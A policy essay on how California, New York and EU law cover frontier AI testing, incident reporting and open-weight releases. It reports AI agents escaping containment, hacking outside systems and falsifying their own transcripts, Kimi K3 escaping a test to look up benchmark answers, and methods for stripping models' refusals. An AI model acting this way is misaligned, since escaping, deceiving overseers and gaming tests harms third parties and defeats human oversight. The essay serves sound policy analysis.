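SB 53 is the milder successor to SB 1047, a 2024 bill that California's governor vetoed, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York also weakened its bill. The version its legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred companies from releasing a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm" and required outside audits, according to eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity",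 as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She and the legislature agreed on amendments that follow California's law and removed both the ban and the audits. A later bill in the New York State Senate would bring back a yearly outside check on whether companies follow their own frameworks.

The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a section of the final act, requires large developers to have a current disclosure statement to "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state. The statement covers only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and the section doesn't mention refusing one because a model is dangerous. A company that fails to file can owe $1,000 a day.

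New York is preparing to enforce the RAISE Act. It has opened registration, and on 17 November Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The federal government may still interfere. In December 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports.

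### What European law leaves out

The EU AI Act excludes models that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research. It also excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or enters service. Its preamble, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, cites respect for the freedom of science as a reason. The exclusions make sense for a doctoral student's project, but the second also seems to cover some of the most dangerous work at a frontier company.

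The Act requires a permit for one type of experiment. A company that wants to test a high-risk system, such as hiring software, on real people before selling it must first get a national authority to approve the plan. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the company may go ahead. A hacking test inside a company's data centre doesn't need approval.

The exclusion for science is also narrower than it looks. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that academics who publish a model online with a paper, as many do, may be liable under the Act. A university group that shares its work could therefore have legal duties that a large company avoids by keeping its model secret.

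Nobody is sure how far the Act covers models that a company uses but never sells. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, sets out the arguments. The Act applies to companies that put AI systems into service, which it defines to include supplying a system "for own use in the Union". On this reading, the Act covers a company whose staff in Paris use an unreleased system. However, the Act treats a "model" separately from the "system" built around it, and the duties on systemic risk depend on placing a model on the market. The preamble exempts some models from the general duties if a company uses them only for minor internal purposes, but says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. That supports covering a frontier model even if the company never sells it.

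Pistillo proposes a compromise in which the Act would apply once staff start using a model for their ordinary work, but not while the company is still testing it or if its sole purpose is scientific research. This fits the Act's text fairly well. It would probably exclude the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, because OpenAI was still testing that model.

The Act's definition of a "serious incident" may also be too narrow for models. Lawmakers wrote it for AI systems, then reused it when they added rules for models after ChatGPT's release. It covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. If "property" means only physical objects, as it seems to for AI systems, an agent can copy a company's private code without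 causing a serious incident.

The European Commission reads the definition more broadly, to include serious cybersecurity breaches. Its reading doesn't bind the courts, but companies have good reason to follow it because only the Commission enforces the rules for AI models. The Commission has also made reporting less risky by not treating a report as an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

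OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face break-in. But it did not report a May 2026 incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software packages, with hundreds of uploads, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. It also has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* suggests that the unclear definition may partly explain this.

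### One dangerous test under three laws

Suppose a company with offices in San Francisco, New York and Paris earns $10 billion a year. It has used 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train a model that it never intends to sell. On 1 February 2027 its staff switch off the model's refusals and begin a hacking test on a closed network. On 4 February the AI agents in the test escape the network and copy private code from a software company in Ohio. Staff discover this on 6 February. Nobody is hurt, and the repairs cost $3 million.

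The company doesn't need anyone's permission to run the test and doesn't have to tell any government beforehand. In California and New York, its published framework must already explain how it manages the risks of internal use, and the company must follow that framework. If the framework doesn't mention hacking tests, there may be little to follow. New York also requires a disclosure statement from the company. Neither state requires a report on the model, because the company isn't releasing it. In the EU, the exclusion for testing probably applies.

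After the escape, the company has to decide whether it was a "critical safety incident", which both states define identically. Three of the four kinds involve death, injury or catastrophic damage, so they don't apply. The fourth is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and it must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

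Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, applied this definition to the Hugging Face break-in and found it uncertain whether the incident met each part, especially the last. After they wrote in July, investigators reported that some agents had falsified their own transcripts. This finding makes the deception easier to show, but not the increase in catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena also point out that a company often can't tell whether an incident meets these conditions until someone has investigated it, yet a report is meant to make an investigation possible.

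If the company decides the definition applies, it must report to New York by 9 February and to California by 21 February. Each report needs only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. If the company decides otherwise, California and New York may learn of the escape only through the next regular summary of its internal risk assessments. SB 53 doesn't say how thorough those assessments must be, and the Institute for Law & AI notes that a company can therefore limit what California learns by assessing less.

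The company may have no obligations to the EU, because the model isn't on the market. If some of the agents ran on a second model that Europeans can already buy, the company would probably have to report the incident, including the unreleased model's part in it. It would have until 11 February to report under the code.

If the escape had caused a single injury, both states would have required a report. If the company had trained the model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, neither would have, even if the model were just as good at hacking. The Institute for Law & AI recommends making companies report events they can observe, such as a model getting around its controls or attacking another computer, whether or not anyone is harmed. California may move toward such a rule, since an executive order directs state officials to propose a definition that covers accidents like the one at Hugging Face.

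### What a permit changes

California already required permits to test another risky technology, self-driving cars. On 14 December 2016, Uber began carrying passengers in San Francisco in self-driving cars with an employee behind the wheel. Twenty companies had permits for such tests, but Uber argued that it didn't need one because a person was supervising each car. Within a week, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles revoked the registrations of 16 Uber cars. Uber trucked them to Arizona, which didn't require a permit and whose governor, Doug Ducey, had publicly welcomed the company.

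On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. But its software switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and its designers had not accounted for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. Uber had also set Volvo's emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's own system was driving.

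The investigators found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. They listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and inadequate safety culture as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's decision to cross where she did and the Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of testing. They recommended that Arizona require companies to submit an application with a plan for managing the risks before testing, and that independent experts judge the applications.

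California's permit requirement might not have saved Herzberg. To get a permit at the time, a company mainly had to carry insurance, train its test drivers and report collisions, and Uber got one in March 2017. Officials might never have found the flaw in its software. The permit system's clearest effect was on what the state had to prove. California stopped Uber within days by showing that it lacked a permit, without having to show that its cars were dangerous. Under SB 53, the attorney general would have to show that a company had broken its own framework, made a false statement or failed to file a document, and could then seek only a fine.

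The Uber case also shows the limits of one state's permit. Uber had to truck its cars across a state line, but an AI company could move an internal test by renting servers elsewhere. A permit for AI tests would therefore work much better at the national level. A state permit for releases would be harder to avoid, because a company can't easily sell to Californians without coming under California law.

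On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless taxis from freeways, and the company then paused freeway rides across the country (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, November 2026). Several of its cars had entered a closed construction area on a freeway, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo's cars continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

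Waymo said there had been no collisions or injuries, which means California restricted the company over a near miss. SB 53 probably wouldn't have required anyone to report a similar near miss involving an AI model. California banned the cars only from the roads where they had gone wrong, whereas the federal government's order to Anthropic in June led the company to switch off two whole models for everyone.

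### The case against prior approval

Waymo's record is also an argument against making companies wait. In an analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, the company found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over the same distance. If that is right, a state that delayed approval for a year could cause more injuries than it prevented, although nobody would blame the regulator for them. The figure is Waymo's own, but the argument would still hold if the true advantage were half as large. Similarly, models that find security flaws can help defenders, who go without that help while a release is delayed.

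Frontier models also change too fast for a slow review. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. A six-month review of the first would have ended in March, when the company would already have wanted to replace it. Companies might also put off small updates, including safety fixes, to avoid a new review.

A long application costs a company like Google very little, but it could ruin a start-up. California and New York avoid much of this problem by placing most duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and a permit system could do the same.

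The hardest objection to answer is that regulators may not know enough. California sends incident reports to its Office of Emergency Services, which mostly deals with disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. New York gave the job to an office in its Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. An official who can't judge a model might approve everything, giving the public false confidence, or refuse anything unfamiliar. Hochul's complaint about specificity also applies, because there is no agreed way to measure "an unreasonable risk of critical harm".

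Regulators in other fields limit delay by setting deadlines. In the United States, a company can normally begin the first human trial of a new drug 30 days after sending its plan to the Food and Drug Administration, unless the agency objects. The EU has the same time limit for its permits to test high-risk AI on people. A similar rule could cover the riskiest internal tests, such as those in which staff remove the refusals of a model that is very good at hacking. A reviewer who had the plan for OpenAI's test in July could have asked why nobody was monitoring the agents' reasoning. Such reviews require expertise, and New York at least has a way to pay for it, because its law makes large developers cover the cost of the office that oversees them.

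### General law

Where no AI rule applies, officials and campaigners have turned to older laws. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, began investigating OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed both companies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026). It reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026).

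A subpoena is a demand for evidence and doesn't mean that either company broke the law. The FTC can use its power over deception against a company that lies about its safeguards. That power is less useful against a company that openly runs a dangerous test, where the FTC would instead have to show that the practice was unfair to consumers. Even so, Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models, so general law may affect models that no AI statute would stop.

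Prosecutors could also try using the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, when a company's AI agents break into someone else's computers. The Institute for Law & AI thinks this approach is worth testing, but a court would have to decide what counts as intent when no one at the company meant to cause the break-in. The institute wants Congress to extend the law to developers who recklessly let their agents break into computers.

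On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (November 2026) reports that the nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote warnings from the companies' leaders that the technology could threaten humanity. The nonprofits could not have sued for penalties under SB 53, because only the attorney general can.

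The plaintiffs face serious obstacles. Since 2004, California's main law on unfair competition has required private plaintiffs to show that they lost money or property, though a nonprofit can sometimes count staff time it diverted to deal with the problem. The companies can also argue that California's legislators considered the dangers of frontier models and chose disclosure over a ban. The plaintiffs can fairly reply that SB 53 states that its duties are additional to those under other laws, so a company that complies with it can still be acting unlawfully. The judge would then have to decide whether the danger justifies stopping the work, and the companies hold most of the evidence.

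## Open-weight releases, which cannot be recalled

A judge who sided with the nonprofits in San Francisco could order OpenAI or Anthropic to switch off a model, because both companies run their models on servers they control. An order to the developer of an open-weight model would remove only the official copy, because anyone can download the weights, run them on their own machines and pass them on. The European Commission's power to recall a model would likewise have little effect once a few thousand people had saved the weights.

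The developer also gives up most of its safeguards. A company that sells access can watch for misuse, ban customers and repair a filter after someone gets past it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) points out that a developer permanently loses these options when it publishes the weights. The downloaded model keeps its refusal training, but users can often undo it easily. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, described the safeguards on such models as "effectively meaningless" in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

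A lone researcher, OpenAI and the Chinese company Moonshot AI have all faced this decision. Each argued that people could already download something about as dangerous, but some checked this far more carefully than others.

### GPT-4chan

Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a popular YouTube channel, built GPT-4chan by further training GPT-J, a freely available language model, on posts from /pol/, an anonymous 4chan message board where many users post racist and antisemitic abuse. He then used the model to run bots on the same board. According to The Gradient, they posed as people and wrote more than 30,000 posts in a few days. In June 2022 Kilcher released a video about the project and put the model on Hugging Face for anyone to download.

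Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and AI safety researcher, said Kilcher's experiment would never have passed an ethics board. Fortune (2022) quotes Oakden-Rayner's mock research plan, in which a bot would post 30,000 discriminatory comments on a forum with many underage users, without telling them or asking for consent. The Zurich team had a committee and ignored it, but Kilcher acted on his own, so no committee reviewed his plan.

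Publishing the model was a separate decision, and some critics treated it as one. In *Decision to Post*, a discussion on the model's Hugging Face page, KCramer could understand building the model but not letting it post unfiltered. Oakden-Rayner also objected to the free download, and proposed requiring researchers to register, describe their project and sign an agreement, as they do for sensitive medical data. Kilcher asked for one concrete harm that people could not have done with GPT-2, GPT-J or "a simple database of swear words".

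Hugging Face could have refused to host the model, and Kilcher had contacted the company before he uploaded it. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the experiment on 4chan "pretty bad and inappropriate". After a lot of internal debate, the company still kept the model, on condition that its page carried warnings and visitors could not run it there. It thought researchers could learn from the model about the darker parts of the internet, which other models also train on. But the criticism continued, and Hugging Face rushed out a feature that restricted downloads, then removed access altogether. By then, people had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times, and one user had put a copy on the Internet Archive.

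Kilcher had a point, because nobody had documented a specific harm from the downloads and others could have trained the same model. But his release saved them the work of training it. He offered to send logs of the bots' conversations to researchers who contacted him, and as The Gradient notes, he could have shared the model the same way. That would have kept most of its research value and made its spread much easier to stop.

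### What OpenAI tested before it released gpt-oss

When OpenAI was preparing gpt-oss in 2025, it had not published a language model's weights since GPT-2. In July it postponed the release a second time to run more safety tests. Sam Altman explained in a post quoted by Silicon UK: "Once weights are out, they can't be pulled back."

An attacker would alter an open-weight model before using it, so testing only the finished model would have missed the main danger. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI altered its model as an attacker might. The researchers assumed a skilled group that could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build such a model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for answering dangerous requests, until it refused almost none. Then they trained one version on biology problems,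 with access to a web browser, and another on 264 hacking puzzles.

The model OpenAI planned to release scored zero on questions about making biological weapons because it refused to answer, while the retrained version outscored human experts. The retrained version still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, and in most of OpenAI's own biology tests it trailed o3, a closed model that the company had rated below its High threshold. The version trained for hacking barely improved and could not complete an attack on any of five simulated networks without help. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded the model did not reach High in either area, even after this training.

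OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with Chinese open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2. On most biology tests, at least one of them already did about as well as gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little to the biological abilities anyone could download, but would not significantly advance them. Kilcher had made the same argument without these measurements. Wallace and colleagues also gave the best objection to it, that a series of open releases could each add very little and together reach a dangerous level.

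Three outside reviewers (METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang) made 22 recommendations about the method. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers marked as urgent. For example, it trained the model on more examples of faulty laboratory procedures and added a test based on procedures that were not available online. It declined to repeat every test with a more elaborate set-up because it expected little gain.

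METR (2025) also asked for clear criteria for a High rating. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds in advance for biology, but did not say what they were. METR could recommend only changes that would take no more than 14 business days, and it did not assess whether OpenAI should publish the weights. It needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account of the review.

OpenAI released gpt-oss on 5 August. Its review was much better than Kilcher's and probably reached the right answer for a model of that strength. However, the review could use only the training methods of 2025, whereas an attacker can apply any method invented since then to the same weights.

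### The open releases of 2026

Moonshot launched Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. The British and American government testing centres, UK AISI and CAISI, examined the hosted version and published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* on 23 July, four days before the weights were due.

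The centres found that K3 was well behind the best American models at hacking but ahead of GLM-5.2, until then the strongest open model. In 41 tests of building exploits, K3 never gained the ability to run its own code on the target, while the strongest models succeeded in an average of 20. On a simulated company network with weak defences, it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The centres could warn people about the model, but they had no power to delay a Chinese company's release.

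After K3's launch, Irregular tested a copy on its own machines. Its report, *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, found that the model was particularly good at turning partial access to a system into a complete attack. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August K3 also escaped from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. OpenAI could hold back GPT-6.1 Astra for similar disobedience. Moonshot can fix such a fault in its next model, but not in the copies of K3 that people have already downloaded.

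Moonshot was more careful with the next version, Kimi K3.1 Pro. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training data so that the model would not push the limits of what people could already download. The company's own test, based on real software flaws, gave these results:

| Open model | Tasks solved |
| --- | --- |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
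| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts (not released) | 90.5% |

The cuts kept K3.1 Pro just below DeepSeek's model, so by Moonshot's standard the release added nothing new. But it solved more than twice as many tasks as K3 had three months earlier. This fits the pattern of successive steps that Wallace and colleagues warned about, although they described small steps and this one was large. Someone who buys hacking data could also undo the cuts by training the model on it again. OpenAI had halved some of the biology data for gpt-oss and found no substantial effect on the model's biology scores.

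Moonshot published the K3.1 Pro weights on 4 November. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* describes two licence conditions, both commercial. A company that sells the model as a service and earns more than $20 million a year needs a separate agreement, and very large products must display the model's name.

Since August 2023, Chinese law has required companies to carry out a security assessment and register their algorithm before offering the public a chatbot capable of influencing opinion. The assessment deals mainly with content, such as forbidden political text, discrimination and breaches of privacy, so a model could pass it and still be very good at writing exploits. The rules apply to services for people in mainland China and do not set a separate test for publishing weights.

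Western companies have also published large models. In late October the French company Mistral released the weights of its trillion-parameter model Large 4, according to The Next Web's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (October 2026). Amazon followed on 1 December with Ergo, which it presented as an American alternative to Chinese models, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (December 2026). Neither government testing centre appears to have published an assessment of either model. If Large 4 passes the EU's computing threshold, Mistral has to test it and reduce its systemic risks even though its weights are open. If Ergo passed the threshold in California's SB 53, Amazon was required to publish a report on it.

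Open models can also be risky for the people who run them. An independent tracker by Gray Swan measured how often instructions hidden in a document could hijack a model. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the rate ranged from 2.3% for Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for an open model from Nvidia.

### How much time does withholding a model buy?

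Open models have usually trailed closed ones by several months. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had contradicted reassuring estimates of a gap of 6 to 12 months between China and the United States. Later measurements suggest that the gap has narrowed but not closed. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted how many days open models took to match earlier frontier scores. Barry, of the research group Epoch AI, made a similar comparison for hacking in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

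| Source | Ability | Open models | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AISI | Hacking | Released January–September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka | General | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |

The figures for hacking matter most here, because hacking was the main reason Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview. They could be too low, since developers sometimes tune their models to do well on popular tests, and AISI found a larger gap on long attacks than on short tasks. They could also be too high, because AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, whereas a determined attacker would.

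Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. If open-weight models lag by four to seven months, they would match it at hacking between early August and early November. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated Critical, on 3 September, so the same lag would end between January and April 2027. Anyone might then be able to download a model about as good at hacking as Astra, without the safeguards that OpenAI relied on. This projection is rough, and AISI warned in July that open models might not repeat the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview had made.

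Risky Biz's *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argues that open models were already extremely useful for attacks. That is true of many attacks, but K3's results in July show that the best closed models could still do things no open model could. A few months is enough time to patch a browser, but it may be too short for many of the open-source projects that Anthropic contacted in the spring, and far too short to replace encryption.

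Cheap open models may weaken access controls sooner than their lag behind closed models suggests. In simulated network attacks run by the company Vals, a DeepSeek open model completed 73% of the tasks, compared with 81% for Daybreak, an OpenAI model available only to trusted partners. The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* reports that an attack cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with another OpenAI model. An attacker may not need the better model if the cheaper one allows ten attempts for the same money.

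### The case for openness

Defenders sometimes need a model without a closed developer's restrictions. In July, Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 after commercial models refused to help it analyse the break-in. "The attacker was bound by no usage policy," the company wrote, as quoted in TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026). Programmes for approved defenders, such as Project Glasswing, would help, but a company under attack can't wait for its application to be approved. Running GLM-5.2 in-house also kept details of the break-in away from other AI companies.

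Open weights also allow scrutiny that no closed developer permits. METR had to leave out its best evidence about Anthropic because the company redacted it. With an open model, any university can examine the parameters, repeat a published test and show that the developer was wrong. The developer also can't quietly change the model between tests. AISI's researchers need weights for some of their safety work.

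The strongest argument for open weights is that they guard against concentrated power. In June, every customer in the world lost access to Fable 5 because of one letter from the US Commerce Secretary. A hospital in Toronto running an open model would have been unaffected. People who worry that a few executives and officials will control the most important technology of the century have good reason to want a version that neither group can switch off. *Untangling AI Openness*, by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, also warns that some proposed licensing rules would amount to a ban on open weights, because they require a developer to keep control of its model after release, which is impossible once the weights are public.

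More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, made a similar case in a letter in July. They accepted that open models carry "real and distinct risks" but urged governments not to prohibit them. By the end of that week the letter had 235 signatories, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. OpenAI signed it, but Anthropic did not. Many signatories would profit from open models (for example, Nvidia sells the chips that run them and Microsoft rents out computers), but the letter could still be right about defenders.

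### Weighing a step that cannot be reversed

For most models, these benefits probably outweigh the harm. But a few models could do enormous damage, and a developer that misjudges one of them can't correct the mistake.

Delaying an open release can be better than publishing at once, even when publishing at once has a positive expected value. Suppose a release has a 90% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 10% chance of doing 60 units of harm. Its expected value is 9 − 6, or +3. Now suppose the developer can first sell supervised access for six months, which reveals whether the model is dangerous but reduces the benefit by 1 unit. The developer then publishes only if the model is safe, and the expected value rises to 90% of 9, or 8.1.

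The example assumes that the trial would reveal the danger, which is doubtful if attackers would retrain the model in ways its customers can't. It also assumes that nobody else publishes an equally capable model in the meantime, which would remove most of the benefit of waiting. The unilateralist's curse applies to this second assumption, because a single optimistic developer anywhere in the world can publish such a model while everyone else is still running trials.

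Some benefits of openness also don't require open weights. Nobel and colleagues argue that developers can open each part of an AI system separately, including its data, code and records of how it behaves. A company that let outsiders inspect those parts would get much of the scrutiny that open weights allow, while keeping the power to withdraw the model. But this wouldn't help the hospital in Toronto, which needs a model it can keep.

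In *Import AI 465*, Jack Clark (2026), who defended OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 and later co-founded Anthropic, expects models like K3 to bring both a boom in new businesses and "various unknown unknowns". He also notes that most AI policy assumes a few companies that can control how people use their models. That assumption fails for open releases, whether or not they do more good than harm.

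The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes exempting American companies' cooperation on security from competition law. In return, the companies would publish capable open models on a regular schedule, after each had passed independent risk evaluations. The think tank admits that the range of models strong enough to compete with China's and safe enough to publish may be narrow. The plan also would not affect Chinese releases.

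A simpler reform would be a longer gap between a model's launch and the publication of its weights, which developers could adopt without a new law. Moonshot left 12 days for K3.1 Pro. The British and American testers published their first results on K3 after seven days, but these covered only one exploit benchmark and one simulated network. The tests didn't include retraining the model, as OpenAI had done with gpt-oss. Sixty days would give outsiders time to try that. Users would wait about two months for the benefits of an open model, but they could still use the developer's hosted version in the meantime.
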